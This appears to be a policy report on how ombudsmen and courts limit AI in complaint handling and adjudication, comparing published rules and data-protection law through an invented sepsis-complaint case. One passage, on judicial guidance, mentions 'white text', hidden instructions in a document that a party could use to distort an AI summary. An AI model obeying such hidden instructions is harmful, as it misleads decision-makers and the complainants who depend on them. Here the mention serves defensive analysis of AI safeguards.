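# Keeping humans as the decision-makers when public bodies use AI in complaints and adjudication

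## How complaints and appeals are decided, and where AI can enter

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, or in some schemes about private firms, and recommends or orders a remedy. The service is free, and complainants do not normally need a lawyer. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on new Ombudsmen scheme*, written for UK government departments, describes the method as inquisitorial, meaning that staff look for the evidence themselves, in private, by examining records and interviewing witnesses. They ask what would be fair and reasonable in the circumstances and do not have to follow precedent strictly. Public bodies normally follow an ombudsman's recommendations but have no legal duty to do so.

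A tribunal works more like a court. It hears appeals against decisions a government department has already made. Each side puts its case to a judge or panel, whose ruling binds the department. A first-instance official makes the original decision. For example, an asylum caseworker in the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, interviews the claimant, reads the evidence and grants or refuses protection. All of these people adjudicate, which means they decide individual cases by applying rules to evidence, but the ways to challenge their decisions differ. A refused asylum claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal. Someone who disagrees with a public-sector ombudsman generally has only judicial review, in which a court decides whether the decision was lawful but does not decide the complaint afresh.

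The cases are often painful. England's health ombudsman, which also covers UK government departments, was called the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) until 1 October 2026, when it became the Public Service Ombudsman. Its role did not change, and most documents about its casework still use the old initials. PHSO's *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* includes the case of a five-year-old boy who died in his cot at a specialist centre, trapped by a loose padded bumper. His foster mother complained that the care regulator had not investigated properly. A case like this involves medical records and a decision that a bereaved person will read.

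The complainant is usually tired by the time she reaches the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which expects people to go through the organisation's own complaints process first. Simon Hoare MP, who chairs the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which scrutinises the ombudsman, called it the "complaint body of last resort" at a hearing published as *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026). The organisation she is complaining about wrote the records and knows how to read them. One hospital trust classed an incident that could have killed someone as "low harm", which meant that it did not have to tell the regulator, and it reported itself only after the ombudsman stepped in. That case appears in the Public Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman launches investigation into duty of candour* (2026), which announces an inquiry into hospitals that are not open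 with families after avoidable harm.

### One complaint from first contact to review

An invented case shows where the choices arise. Derek Pickering, 71, goes into an NHS hospital on a Thursday with a chest infection and dies of sepsis that Sunday. His widow, Joan, believes that nurses saw him getting worse on Saturday night and that no doctor came for hours. The hospital trust has told her in writing that staff "acted promptly".

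Joan telephones the ombudsman. An intake caseworker has to work out whether she wants an investigation or only information. Under PHSO's internal casework manual, *Service Model Policy and Guidance*, staff record an unclear contact as an "enquiry" and a grievance against an organisation within PHSO's powers as a "complaint". Health complaints must also be in writing, so staff will usually close a telephone complaint as "not properly made" and point the caller to the form. If Joan hangs up believing she has complained, she may lose months, and PHSO will later consider whether she complained to it within 12 months of learning about the problem.

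When Joan's form arrives, PHSO begins checks that it aims to finish within five working days, according to its *How we deal with complaints*. The intake caseworker asks whether PHSO can investigate this organisation and this issue (it cannot look at private treatment that the NHS did not fund), and whether Joan has finished the trust's own complaints process. Much of this is mechanical, but some of it is not. If the trust's letter closes by offering her a meeting, the caseworker could read it as a final reply, and the case would go forward, or as a sign that the trust is still dealing with the complaint, and Joan would have to go back to the trust. The manual requires the caseworker to try telephoning her before turning the case down. If the caseworker wrongly turns it down, nobody at the ombudsman will look at Derek's notes.

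Most complaints end after initial checks. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) made 28,311 of its 37,454 decisions in 2024–25, about three in four, at that stage. Another 8,363 followed a "primary investigation", a closer look that may or may not lead further, 58 cases ended in mediation, and 722, about one in fifty, were decided after a detailed investigation. The pattern is similar at the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (SPSO), which closed 6,075 complaints in 2025–26, only 163 of them at the investigation stage, according to its *2025-26 Complaints statistics*. Plenty of the early closures will have been right, since some people write before they have complained to the organisation at all, but the totals cannot show how many were wrong.

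Joan's complaint passes the checks and moves to prioritisation. The intake caseworker assigns it to a general caseworker, a senior one or the "complex and significant" group, and can ask a manager to move it up the queue in exceptional circumstances, such as a complainant's terminal illness. To decide whether PHSO should investigate, staff then ask whether the trust may have got something wrong, whether Joan could take legal action instead, and whether mediation might help. They also rate the harm on a severity scale. PHSO's *How we prioritise cases to have the most impact* adds wider criteria, including public interest and signs of a problem that affects many people, and its *Our strategy 2025 to 2026* describes a scored test of four questions, the Public Value Model. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO), which handles complaints about English councils and care providers,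 also asks both whether it can investigate and whether it should, according to its *How we deal with your complaint*.

PHSO staff judge severity from what the complainant says, so a plain or clumsy account of a serious event may rank below a fluent account of a lesser one. Senior leaders also review the criteria every six months, may adjust them to change how many cases PHSO accepts, and apply the changes to complaints already in the queue. Joan's case could therefore meet the criteria when she sends it but not when a caseworker reaches it. The checks and the prioritising together make up intake triage, the first sorting of cases. This sorting settles whether the body can take a case, how urgent it is and whether it goes forward.

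File preparation is the work done on an accepted case before anyone decides it. It includes sorting, bundling, summarising and dating documents. A caseworker also chooses which records to request from the trust and whether to ask an independent clinician for advice. If the caseworker requests the doctors' notes but not the nurses' observation charts, the file will lack the Saturday-night readings and the clinician will give an opinion based on incomplete evidence.

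The caseworker then needs a chronology, a dated list of the events in a case, each linked to the document that proves it. For Derek, it might show that his temperature and heart rate were up at 23:40 on Saturday (observation chart) and that a doctor first reviewed him at 06:15 on Sunday (medical notes). PHSO's manual then sets out the questions to answer in order: what happened, what should have happened, whether there was a gap, whether the care fell so far below the standard that it amounted to service failure, and whether that caused an injustice which nobody has put right. Every later answer depends on the first. If the chronology wrongly puts the doctor's review at 00:15, a wait of more than six and a half hours becomes 35 minutes, and the trust's claim that it acted "promptly" looks fair.

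The caseworker then sends a draft report, called the provisional view, to Joan and to the trust, and each can comment before the decision becomes final. This is Joan's best chance to catch a mistake, but she can only catch what she can see from the draft. The trust's clinicians can check every line against the chart, which Joan may not know exists.

PHSO's final report either upholds the complaint or does not. An upheld complaint can bring an apology, a payment and a plan to stop the same thing happening again. The payments are often small. In one case, PHSO recommended £550 after a hospital trust missed chances to treat a 93-year-old woman's pressure sore and she ended up in a nursing home. If the decision is wrong, Joan would mainly lose an independent finding about how her husband was treated, and the change on the ward that might have followed.

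Joan can ask for a review, and PHSO staff decide whether to look at her case again. After that, her only option is the courts. Rebecca Hilsenrath, PHSO's chief executive, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that a caseworker who does not uphold a complaint may receive a 20-page challenge half an hour later, often citing irrelevant law and apparently written with AI. If Joan sends a challenge like this and it contains one good point about the time of the doctor's visit, a reviewer has to find that point among the rest.

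### Placing AI on the same path

Ombudsmen are looking at AI partly because they have more complaints than they can handle. Hilsenrath forecast that the number of complaints needing investigation would rise by more than 25% in the year to March 2026, leaving about 3,400 cases without a caseworker, and said that PHSO was aiming to become 10% more efficient by using digital tools. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, expects 228,600 new complaints in its current year, 15% more than it budgeted for, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. Both bodies attribute part of the rise to complainants' own use of AI. PHSO bases this on what its staff see in casework, and at the time of the hearing it had only got as far as commissioning research on what drives demand.

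The tasks that a body might hand to software line up with the stages of Joan's complaint.

| AI task | Stage | What it could produce in Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Enquiry | A chatbot's explanation that she must complain to the trust first |
| Classifying | Initial checks | A label: "hospital, death, sepsis", or "not ready for us" |
| Scoring | Prioritisation | A number for the severity of the harm |
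| Retrieving | Gathering records | The pages, out of several hundred, that mention his temperature |
| Summarising | File preparation | Half a page on his last three days |
| Dating | Chronology | "06:15, first doctor's review", with a link to the note |
| Recommending | Before the provisional view | "Uphold: delay in calling a doctor" |
| Drafting | Provisional view, final report, reply to a review request | Findings and reasons for the caseworker to edit |
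| Deciding | Any stage, most easily the initial checks | A closure letter that no member of staff has read |

Several of these uses are already in place or under consideration. LGSCO has launched an online assistant that answers the public's questions about making a complaint. It is also considering AI for administrative tasks in investigations (*Introducing the new virtual assistant*). PHSO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) covers summaries, recommendations and evidence retrieval for caseworkers, as well as automated support for the public. The policy sets terms for these uses but does not show that caseworkers already have the tools.

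Very different kinds of AI system can perform the same task. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides public-sector AI into five classes, but three broader ones are enough for complaint handling.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in code, such as "flag any complaint about events more than 12 months old". Anyone with access can read the rule, but a rule that looks neutral may still treat some groups unfairly in practice.

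Statistical scoring systems use formulas derived from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a regression model whose weights an auditor can inspect. More complex models are hard even for experts to inspect.

A large language model learns from vast amounts of general text to predict what comes next, and staff steer it with written instructions. It can summarise, date and draft documents, and it usually comes from an outside company that the public body does not control. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Developers can also connect a language model to other software so that it carries out a series of steps by itself. Rystrøm and colleagues call this an agentic system.

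The usual safeguard for nearly every row of the table is a human in the loop, meaning that a person has to act before the system's output takes effect. Its known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out. Omissions are harder to guard against, because a caseworker who reads "06:15, first doctor's review" can check the time against the note, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look for the 23:40 readings if the summary leaves them out. PHSO gives relying on an inaccurate, unchecked AI summary as an example of an incident that staff must report.

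Many ombudsmen and courts have published a human decision rule, a commitment that people and not AI will make their decisions. Applying the rule requires knowing which steps count as decisions. Researchers sometimes classify AI by whether it suggests a judgement, takes over part of one or replaces it, but as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, a system that "suggests" may supply a single risk score or several paragraphs of prose. The caseworker who signs the final report on Derek Pickering's care has clearly decided something. Whoever sends Joan back to the trust at the initial checks seems to have done so too, and the Scottish ombudsman's *Complaints and enquiries determined by sector and outcome 2025-26* includes a stage named "Triage and Early Decision". It is harder to say whether a severity score that keeps her complaint in the queue until the criteria change counts as a decision, or whether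 a summary that leaves out one line of a chart does.

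## What ombudsmen and courts have promised

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO) has published one of the plainest rules reserving decisions for humans. The first principle of its *AI Strategy*, dated April 2025, is "AI will not make our decisions", and staff may use AI only as a tool to help them reach their own. When LGSCO launched its online assistant in January 2026, the ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, promised that "a real person" would continue to make every decision.

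Neither document defines "decision". Someone who has complained about a care home could take the promise to cover everything from the first reply to the final report. On a narrower reading, LGSCO could keep the promise while software ranked the complaints and chose the pages each investigator read. The online assistant already comes close to making decisions, because it explains what LGSCO can and cannot look at. LGSCO tested it before launch and keeps it under review, but someone who gets a wrong answer from it may give up before anyone at LGSCO makes a decision.

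LGSCO planned to pick at least five uses of AI by March 2026 and to roll out the successful ones fully by March 2027. Its strategy describes these uses only as help with repetitive or time-consuming work, which could mean typing up notes or sorting the queue of complaints.

### PHSO's change between 2024 and 2026

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) began with a stricter promise and later narrowed it. In its *AI Governance Framework*, which its senior information risk owner approved on 7 November 2024, PHSO promised to "never automate casework decisions" and not to use AI to "determine conditions for access". It also promised that a person would take part in every use of AI. Its examples were modest. A tool might mark personal details for redaction, and a member of staff would confirm them before publication. Another might match invoices to purchase orders, and a finance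 officer would check the payments before they were made.

PHSO's main reason was that a faulty AI system can repeat the same mistake across every complaint and so restrict access to justice, whereas a caseworker's unconscious bias affects only that caseworker's own cases. PHSO pointed out that some complainants are distressed or vulnerable, and wrote that it needed "above all, to be human". It also doubted that it could meet the conditions for solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the UK's data protection rules.

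Under the framework, staff scored each proposed tool by multiplying the sensitivity of the information by the riskiness of the technology, each rated from 1 to 5. A high enough score barred the project. A tool with no human in the loop was rated 4 or 5 for technology risk. Investigation evidence was rated 5 for sensitivity, so software that handled it without a human would have scored at least 20 out of 25.

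In a new policy, which its executive team approved on 4 February 2026, PHSO promises not to use AI to decide "a complaint that has passed through our triage stage". Human caseworkers will make those decisions. If AI makes an automated decision during triage, PHSO will be legally responsible for it and staff will carry out reviews as a safeguard. Complainants may also ask for a person to review any decision that AI has made alone. The policy permits automated triage but does not show that PHSO uses it, and PHSO promises to put the legal safeguards in place before it does.

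PHSO has also narrowed its promise to involve a person in every use of AI. Trained staff must now review and validate AI outputs that form part of an investigation, but not those used before an investigation begins. In the policy, PHSO does not explain the change or list the 2024 framework among related documents. Its stated aims are general, such as efficiency and a better experience for complainants. The growing caseload may have contributed to the change, since it gives PHSO a reason to look for savings at the stage where most complaints end.

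The new rule could leave out most of PHSO's decisions. The policy does not define the triage stage. If triage means the initial checks, the promise of a human decision would cover about one in four decisions (9,143 of 37,454, on 2024–25 figures).

The difference would matter in Joan Pickering's case, where the trust's letter ends by offering her a meeting. Under the 2024 promise, a person had to decide whether that letter was a final reply. Under the 2026 policy, software could decide, and Joan might receive a closure email that nobody at PHSO had read. Human review would solve this if staff checked every refusal before it was sent. If they checked only on request, Joan would have to realise that the software had misread the letter, and many people in her position would assume that the ombudsman knew its own rules. The policy does not specify which kind of review PHSO means. An automated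 refusal would also be hard to reconcile with PHSO's casework manual, which requires a telephone call first.

Automation could still help at this stage, because an accurate answer within a minute would serve people who have come to PHSO too early better than the same answer after five working days. In 2024, PHSO was worried about wrong answers at scale. That would be much less of a concern if software could only pass complaints forward and a person handled every refusal, but the 2026 policy does not distinguish between passing a complaint forward and refusing it.

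### Refusing and ranking complaints

As of December 2025, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, did not use AI to prioritise complaints or to assess their admissibility, which means checking whether the office can take them. At the end of the process, staff could use AI to improve the clarity and style of letters, recommendations and decisions. PHSO's 2026 policy reserves the later decisions for people but allows AI at intake, so Joan would be better protected against a wrong refusal under the European rule.

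The European Ombudsman still uses AI on every online complaint, because its office automatically runs each one through the European Commission's machine translation. The person who judges admissibility may therefore be relying partly on a translation that nobody has checked. The Commission is one of the bodies the ombudsman investigates, but their agreement bars Commission staff from seeing case material without the ombudsman's permission.

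Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, bars staff from using AI to exercise a discretionary legal power. The examples in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) include deciding what action to take on any complaint. The ban does not cover categorising, allocating and triaging complaints, which the office regards as internal administration, if these tasks "do not change the outcome" for the people affected. According to its *AI Transparency Statement*, updated in April 2026, the office already uses AI to write short summaries of complaints, which help staff find the right team and spot the most urgent cases.

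The condition about outcomes is sensible, but the office has to apply it before it knows the outcome. If a summary of Joan's complaint mentioned the trust's slow reply but left out her husband's death, her case could wait for months behind less serious ones. At PHSO, the acceptance criteria can change during that time, so the wait could also determine whether anyone investigated.

The NSW Ombudsman handles complaints about public bodies in the Australian state of New South Wales. The ombudsman's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows staff to use only the AI tools on an approved register, and only for the purposes listed there. The policy bans two uses outright, recruitment decisions and the analysis of government financial information, but it does not ban using AI for complaint decisions. A general principle requires that AI-based functions and decisions always remain open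 to human review and intervention, which implies that there may be AI-based decisions to review. How staff may use AI on complaints therefore depends on the register, which the ombudsman or a committee can change.

Industry schemes have made similar promises. The Energy and Water Ombudsman of South Australia (EWOSA) handles complaints about energy and water companies. Its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* rules out AI for "final decisions" about complaints and says staff remain responsible for assessments. The statement does not mention using AI to refuse or rank cases.

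EWOSA also uses AI before any member of staff sees a complaint. Its online form prompts people with follow-up questions and suggested improvements where their account is unclear. That could help someone whose plain description of a serious event would otherwise rank too low. It could also lead people to describe what happened in the software's terms rather than their own, and a rule about who makes decisions cannot prevent that.

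### Summaries, recommendations and drafts

Most of these bodies accept AI summaries if staff check them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman compares this kind of help to a memorandum from a colleague who has no power to decide the case. The comparison is imperfect because a decision-maker can ask a colleague what she left out and why. The office adds conditions that partly address this problem. The decision-maker must be independently satisfied of the relevant circumstances and should personally consider each party's arguments, which is difficult to do from a summary alone.

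Ombudsmen differ more on whether AI may make recommendations. PHSO allows AI to give caseworkers recommendations, subject to testing and monitoring. Under the Commonwealth Ombudsman's policy, staff should not ask AI to recommend a specific decision. If it suggests one unprompted, they should record that they considered the matter independently. The European Ombudsman's office does not use AI to "make recommendations", although this may refer to the formal recommendations that the ombudsman sends to institutions rather than to suggestions for caseworkers.

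Staff can easily bypass a ban on AI recommendations without meaning to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman allows staff to use AI to identify information relevant to a decision. In Derek Pickering's case, a useful answer would list his readings at 23:40, the doctor's first review at 06:15 and the standard for how quickly a doctor should have come. That list would point towards upholding the complaint about as clearly as an explicit recommendation would.

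The Commonwealth Ombudsman has the strictest rule on drafting. Its staff must not use AI to generate text for anything that leaves the office, from an email to a final report, but they may ask it for a structure, subheadings or comments on a draft they have written. The office reasons that AI text often contains plausible errors that a proof-reader will struggle to spot, and that people might doubt whether anyone had thought independently about the matter. It may relax the rule once it has more experience.

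Other bodies allow more. EWOSA staff use AI to help draft correspondence and reports, and must approve any substantive letter before it goes out. PHSO requires a clear label on content generated entirely by AI, but exempts tools that help with drafting. The NSW Ombudsman lets staff use AI text if they rewrite it until it is substantially their own work, and expects them to keep a record, such as a marked-up copy of the edits. Its policy also requires a check that the evidence supports each conclusion. This is more useful than the rewriting rule, because a caseworker can change every sentence of a finding without reconsidering the finding.

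### What judges have agreed to

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires judges in England and Wales to "always read the underlying documents". None of the ombudsmen's AI policies includes this rule. The guidance also covers tribunal members, including judges who hear asylum appeals. It accepts the use of AI to summarise long texts, with care over accuracy, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis.

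Reading the documents can reveal omissions that checking a summary often misses. A judge could use an AI chronology to navigate a bundle of medical records and still find the 23:40 readings it had left out. The guidance also warns about "white text", instructions in a document that software can read but people cannot see. A party could use white text to distort a summary, and a judge who had read the document itself would be harder to mislead. But she would save less time, which makes the rule burdensome for an ombudsman with thousands of cases waiting.

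In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary undertakes to use AI to "support but not replace" judicial decision-making. The statement bars AI tools from deciding the outcome of a case or displacing judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Scottish Legal News' *England* adds the assessment of evidence to the list. According to Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026), the responsible judge must also review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The judiciary has piloted AI for summarising, building chronologies and analysing documents, partly to find out how much human checking the results need.

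Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the statement. He becomes Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, in November. In 2023 he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment and called it "jolly useful". In his defence, quoted by Legal Cheek, he said he took full responsibility for the text, already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. That is a good but demanding test for safe drafting. A caseworker who opens several hundred pages of hospital records does not know the answer yet, and may be using an AI summary to find it.

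Quebec's courts have gone further than those in England and Wales. According to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, the issue became more urgent for them after the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a ruling had referred to cases that did not exist. Their new guidelines bar judges from using AI to assess evidence or credibility, characterise facts, determine the outcome or draft those parts of a decision. Judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information within specified sources. However, they should not give it draft judgments or notes on ongoing cases, which limits what they can use it to rephrase.

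The ban in Quebec applies to any use that has the "effect or purpose" of determining the outcome, interpreting disputed facts or formulating the reasons. Because the ban covers effect as well as purpose, it applies to a summary that settles a dispute about when the doctor arrived, even if the judge asked for the summary purely to save time. But a judge who does not know what a summary has left out cannot judge its effect, which is the same difficulty as with the Commonwealth Ombudsman's condition about triage.

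### The published rules side by side

In this table, "allowed" includes uses that a body permits only with conditions, such as human checking. "Silent" means the published rule does not settle the point. The Quebec entries follow Global News's account.

| Activity | PHSO 2024 | PHSO 2026 | LGSCO | European Ombudsman | Commonwealth Ombudsman | NSW Ombudsman | EWOSA | Judges, England and Wales | Judges, Quebec |
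|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check admissibility | Excluded | Allowed | Silent | Excluded | Excluded | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Prioritise | Silent | Allowed | Silent | Excluded | Allowed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Summarise | Silent | Allowed | Silent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Silent |
| Recommend | Silent | Allowed | Silent | Excluded | Excluded | Silent | Silent | Silent | Excluded |
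| Draft the decision | Silent | Allowed | Silent | Allowed (style only) | Excluded | Allowed (if rewritten) | Allowed | Silent | Excluded |
| Decide | Excluded | Excluded after triage | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Silent (human review required) | Excluded if final | Excluded | Excluded |

PHSO's 2026 entries for admissibility and prioritising are based on the assumption that both belong to its triage stage. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is marked "excluded" for admissibility because AI may not decide what action to take, but AI could still sort incoming complaints for a person to accept or refuse. EWOSA tells staff to verify "findings and recommendations" in work that AI has helped to write, so it is not entirely silent on recommendations, and some of these drafts may contain them.

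### What "humans make all decisions" covers

The bodies appear to nearly agree on the bottom row, which is the one they put in their public statements. Its meaning depends on how they fill in the rows above. If only the report at the end of a detailed investigation counted as a decision, a promise that humans make all decisions would have covered only 722 of PHSO's cases in 2024–25. If every refusal also counted, it would have covered all 37,454. If ranking counted too, the promise would also have covered people still waiting in the queue for a decision.

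Software that recommends a decision raises a different problem, because a person still signs it. Suppose PHSO's software marks Joan's complaint "do not uphold" and a caseworker agrees after ten minutes. PHSO could truthfully tell Joan that a human had made the decision. But whether the caseworker would have reached the same view from the observation chart alone depends on how people respond to recommendations, which a rule about who signs doesn't address.

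The wording also matters because "AI will not decide" is a weaker promise than "a person will decide". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's definition of AI excludes rule-based automation, so its AI policy would not cover a simple program that closed every complaint about events more than 12 months old. The office's legal reasoning would still be an obstacle to using such a program, because the office believes that automating a statutory decision generally requires express authority from parliament, and it has none. LGSCO's promise of "a real person" covers both simple programs and language models, as did PHSO's 2024 promise never to "automate" casework decisions.

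Bodies that choose wide rules tend to justify them by their authority to decide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman relies on the law that gives its staff their powers. Quebec's courts argue that AI has "neither judgment nor conscience" and cannot be held to account. These arguments would hold even if the software were very accurate, but PHSO's 2024 argument from scale depended on how often the software would be wrong, so it could weaken as the tools improved.

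The reasons for narrower rules are mostly about capacity. LGSCO wants AI to take over repetitive tasks so that its staff can remedy more injustice. That is a serious reason, because waiting a year for a caseworker also harms a complainant. But it justifies using AI to copy details from a letter into a form much better than it justifies using AI to refuse cases, where saving staff time may mean that some people never get a hearing. PHSO's 2026 policy allows both uses and gives no separate reason for using AI to refuse cases.

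### How firm the promises are

These documents can change. The European Ombudsman's notice describes its practice at one date, and the office expects to update it as its pilots produce results. PHSO reviews its policy every year and expects to amend it often. It changed its 2024 promise, which included the word "never", less than 15 months after making it.

Most of the rules also depend on staff following instructions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman ranks five ways to control the risks of AI, from changing the work so that the risk does not arise, which is the strongest, to telling staff not to use a tool in a certain way, which is the weakest. Its own rule against asking AI to recommend a decision is of the weakest kind. The office also requires banned uses to be blocked wherever possible when a general-purpose tool is approved, but a language model that can summarise a complaint can usually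 also suggest how to decide it.

Complainants will often find it hard to tell whether staff have kept to the rules. PHSO gives them the right to know when it has used AI and what part the AI played. Judges in England and Wales generally have no duty to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, including any use of AI. The NSW Ombudsman requires a log entry when AI has helped with published or decision-related material, but does not require a notice on the published document.

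Record-keeping varies just as much. PHSO promises to log every prompt, input and output. The Commonwealth Ombudsman regards most AI summaries as temporary working material that it does not normally have to keep. If Joan challenged a decision under PHSO's policy, a reviewer could compare the AI summary with the observation chart and see that the summary left out the 23:40 readings. Under the Commonwealth policy, the summary might no longer exist, leaving the reviewer with only the caseworker's record of how and why the decision was made.

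## What the law counts as a human decision

Whether a human has made a decision depends on which body of law applies. In data protection law, the test is how much a person contributed to an outcome and how seriously the outcome affects someone. In administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, the test is whether the right person used the power and considered the right things. Under the EU's AI Act, the main test is the purpose of the software. The same tool can be lawful under one of these tests and a problem under another.

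Three uses of AI in Joan Pickering's complaint show the differences. In the first, software scores her complaint as "not ready for us" and emails her a closure letter that nobody at PHSO has read. In the second, a language model builds the chronology of Derek's last days and a caseworker relies on it. In the third, a language model drafts the reasons for not upholding the complaint and a caseworker signs them. PHSO is a UK body, so the EU rules would apply only if Joan's case had arisen in a member state. They are still useful because the UK's data protection rules grew out of the EU's, and the AI Act has the most detailed published guidance on where preparation ends.

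### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise such decisions with safeguards.

In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to explain its scoring. It withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

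In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The evidence was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Cloisters, *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). The court also feared that companies could get round Article 22 if a score counted only as a "preparatory act" (quoted in Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). Ombudsmen use much the same word for the work they want to give to AI. Article 22's ban applies whether or not the person objects (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*), so Joan would not have to know about it to benefit.

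If software closed Joan's complaint by itself, the decision would clearly be automated, but it might not affect her enough to fall under Article 22. Her legal rights against the hospital trust would stay the same, and she could come back once the trust had finished with her complaint. But she might lose her only chance of a free, independent investigation into her husband's care. A final refusal is more likely to count as "similarly significant" than a message telling her to return later, although the message has the same effect in practice if she gives up.

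The SCHUFA ruling matters more if a caseworker approves each closure, because the "not ready" label may itself count as the decision if staff follow it almost every time. The comparison is limited, since the ruling was about a prediction of a person's behaviour, while the label describes a complaint. The court was also concerned that when one company produces a score and a lender uses it to decide, the lender cannot explain the score. An ombudsman that runs its own software can explain the result, but one that buys scores from a supplier is in much the same position as the lender.

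The chronology is probably outside Article 22. It may contain the fact that settles the case, but it does not point to an outcome the way a low credit score does. That would change if the software also marked the doctor's response "within target", because the mark would work like a score.

Where software drafts the reasons for decisions, a public body could measure how far its staff "draw strongly" on it by counting how often they reject the draft's outcome. A low rejection rate could still suggest strong reliance even if the drafts were good, because the CJEU's reasoning did not depend on whether lenders were right to trust the scores.

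### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026, without affecting earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

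A public body may therefore make many solely automated decisions that it could not have made before. It must tell the person about the decision, let her put her side and contest the result, and provide a human who can intervene. PHSO approved its policy permitting automated triage the day before these rules took effect. They removed much of the obstacle PHSO had seen in the old Article 22, although PHSO does not give this as a reason in the policy.

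The rules are tighter for sensitive information, including health data, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes. A solely automated decision that relies on such information generally needs either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract. The tighter rules would cover many health complaints but might not cover Joan's. UK data protection law protects only living people, so Derek's observation chart is no longer his personal data. Joan's complaint is still her personal data, and the tighter rules would apply if it described her own depression since his death and the software used that. If Derek had survived and complained himself, his medical records would have had the extra protection.

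Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The parallel rule for law-enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, uses the same phrase. Anyone applying the test to an ordinary public body must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her health or reliability. The more the decision relied on profiling, the harder it is to show that a human was meaningfully involved.

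The legislation does not set a minimum reading time or list the documents a reviewer must open, but the ICO's guidance provides some of the detail. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises what the regulator expects of employers: a human must take an active and genuine part, be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have authority to change the outcome. The same points apply to a caseworker, whose review is meaningful when they consider the case and have the authority and information to reach a different result.

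The ICO published its updated guidance, including *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), as a draft on 31 March 2026. It consulted until 29 May and expected to finish the guidance in the summer, according to Hogan Lovells (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft, refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. So a public body's assurance that "a human is involved" is weak evidence that the involvement meets the test.

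Under these rules, the emailed closure of Joan's complaint would be solely automated, and PHSO would owe her the safeguards if the closure had a significant enough effect. Offering a human review afterwards would not make it a human decision, because the reviewer would be involved only after the decision had taken effect. PHSO would need someone to look at the case and read the trust's letter before the email went out, because a caseworker who saw only the label "not ready for us" would have the authority to change the outcome but no reason to do so.

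A caseworker who uses the AI chronology still weighs the facts and decides whether the trust failed Derek, so there is some human involvement. But if the chronology leaves out the 23:40 readings and she never opens the observation chart, she decides without information that would have changed her mind. It is unclear whether this makes her involvement less than meaningful. A court might instead accept that she took the decision and treat the missing evidence as a separate legal error.

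Whether the caseworker makes the decision herself when she signs the draft reasons depends on what she does beforehand. If she has read the records and formed a view, the draft saves her typing. If she reads only the draft and finds it convincing, her approval looks more like signing a decision she didn't make. The final report could be identical in both cases, so PHSO would need some record of her work to prove which had happened.

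### Who holds the power to decide

A public body can act only within its legal powers, whether or not it uses AI. Under the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967, which covers complaints about UK government departments, the ombudsman decides whether to start, continue or drop an investigation "in accordance with his own discretion". The ombudsman can authorise officers to carry out these functions. Joan's complaint is about a hospital, so it falls under the Health Service Commissioners Act 1993, which gives a similar discretion.

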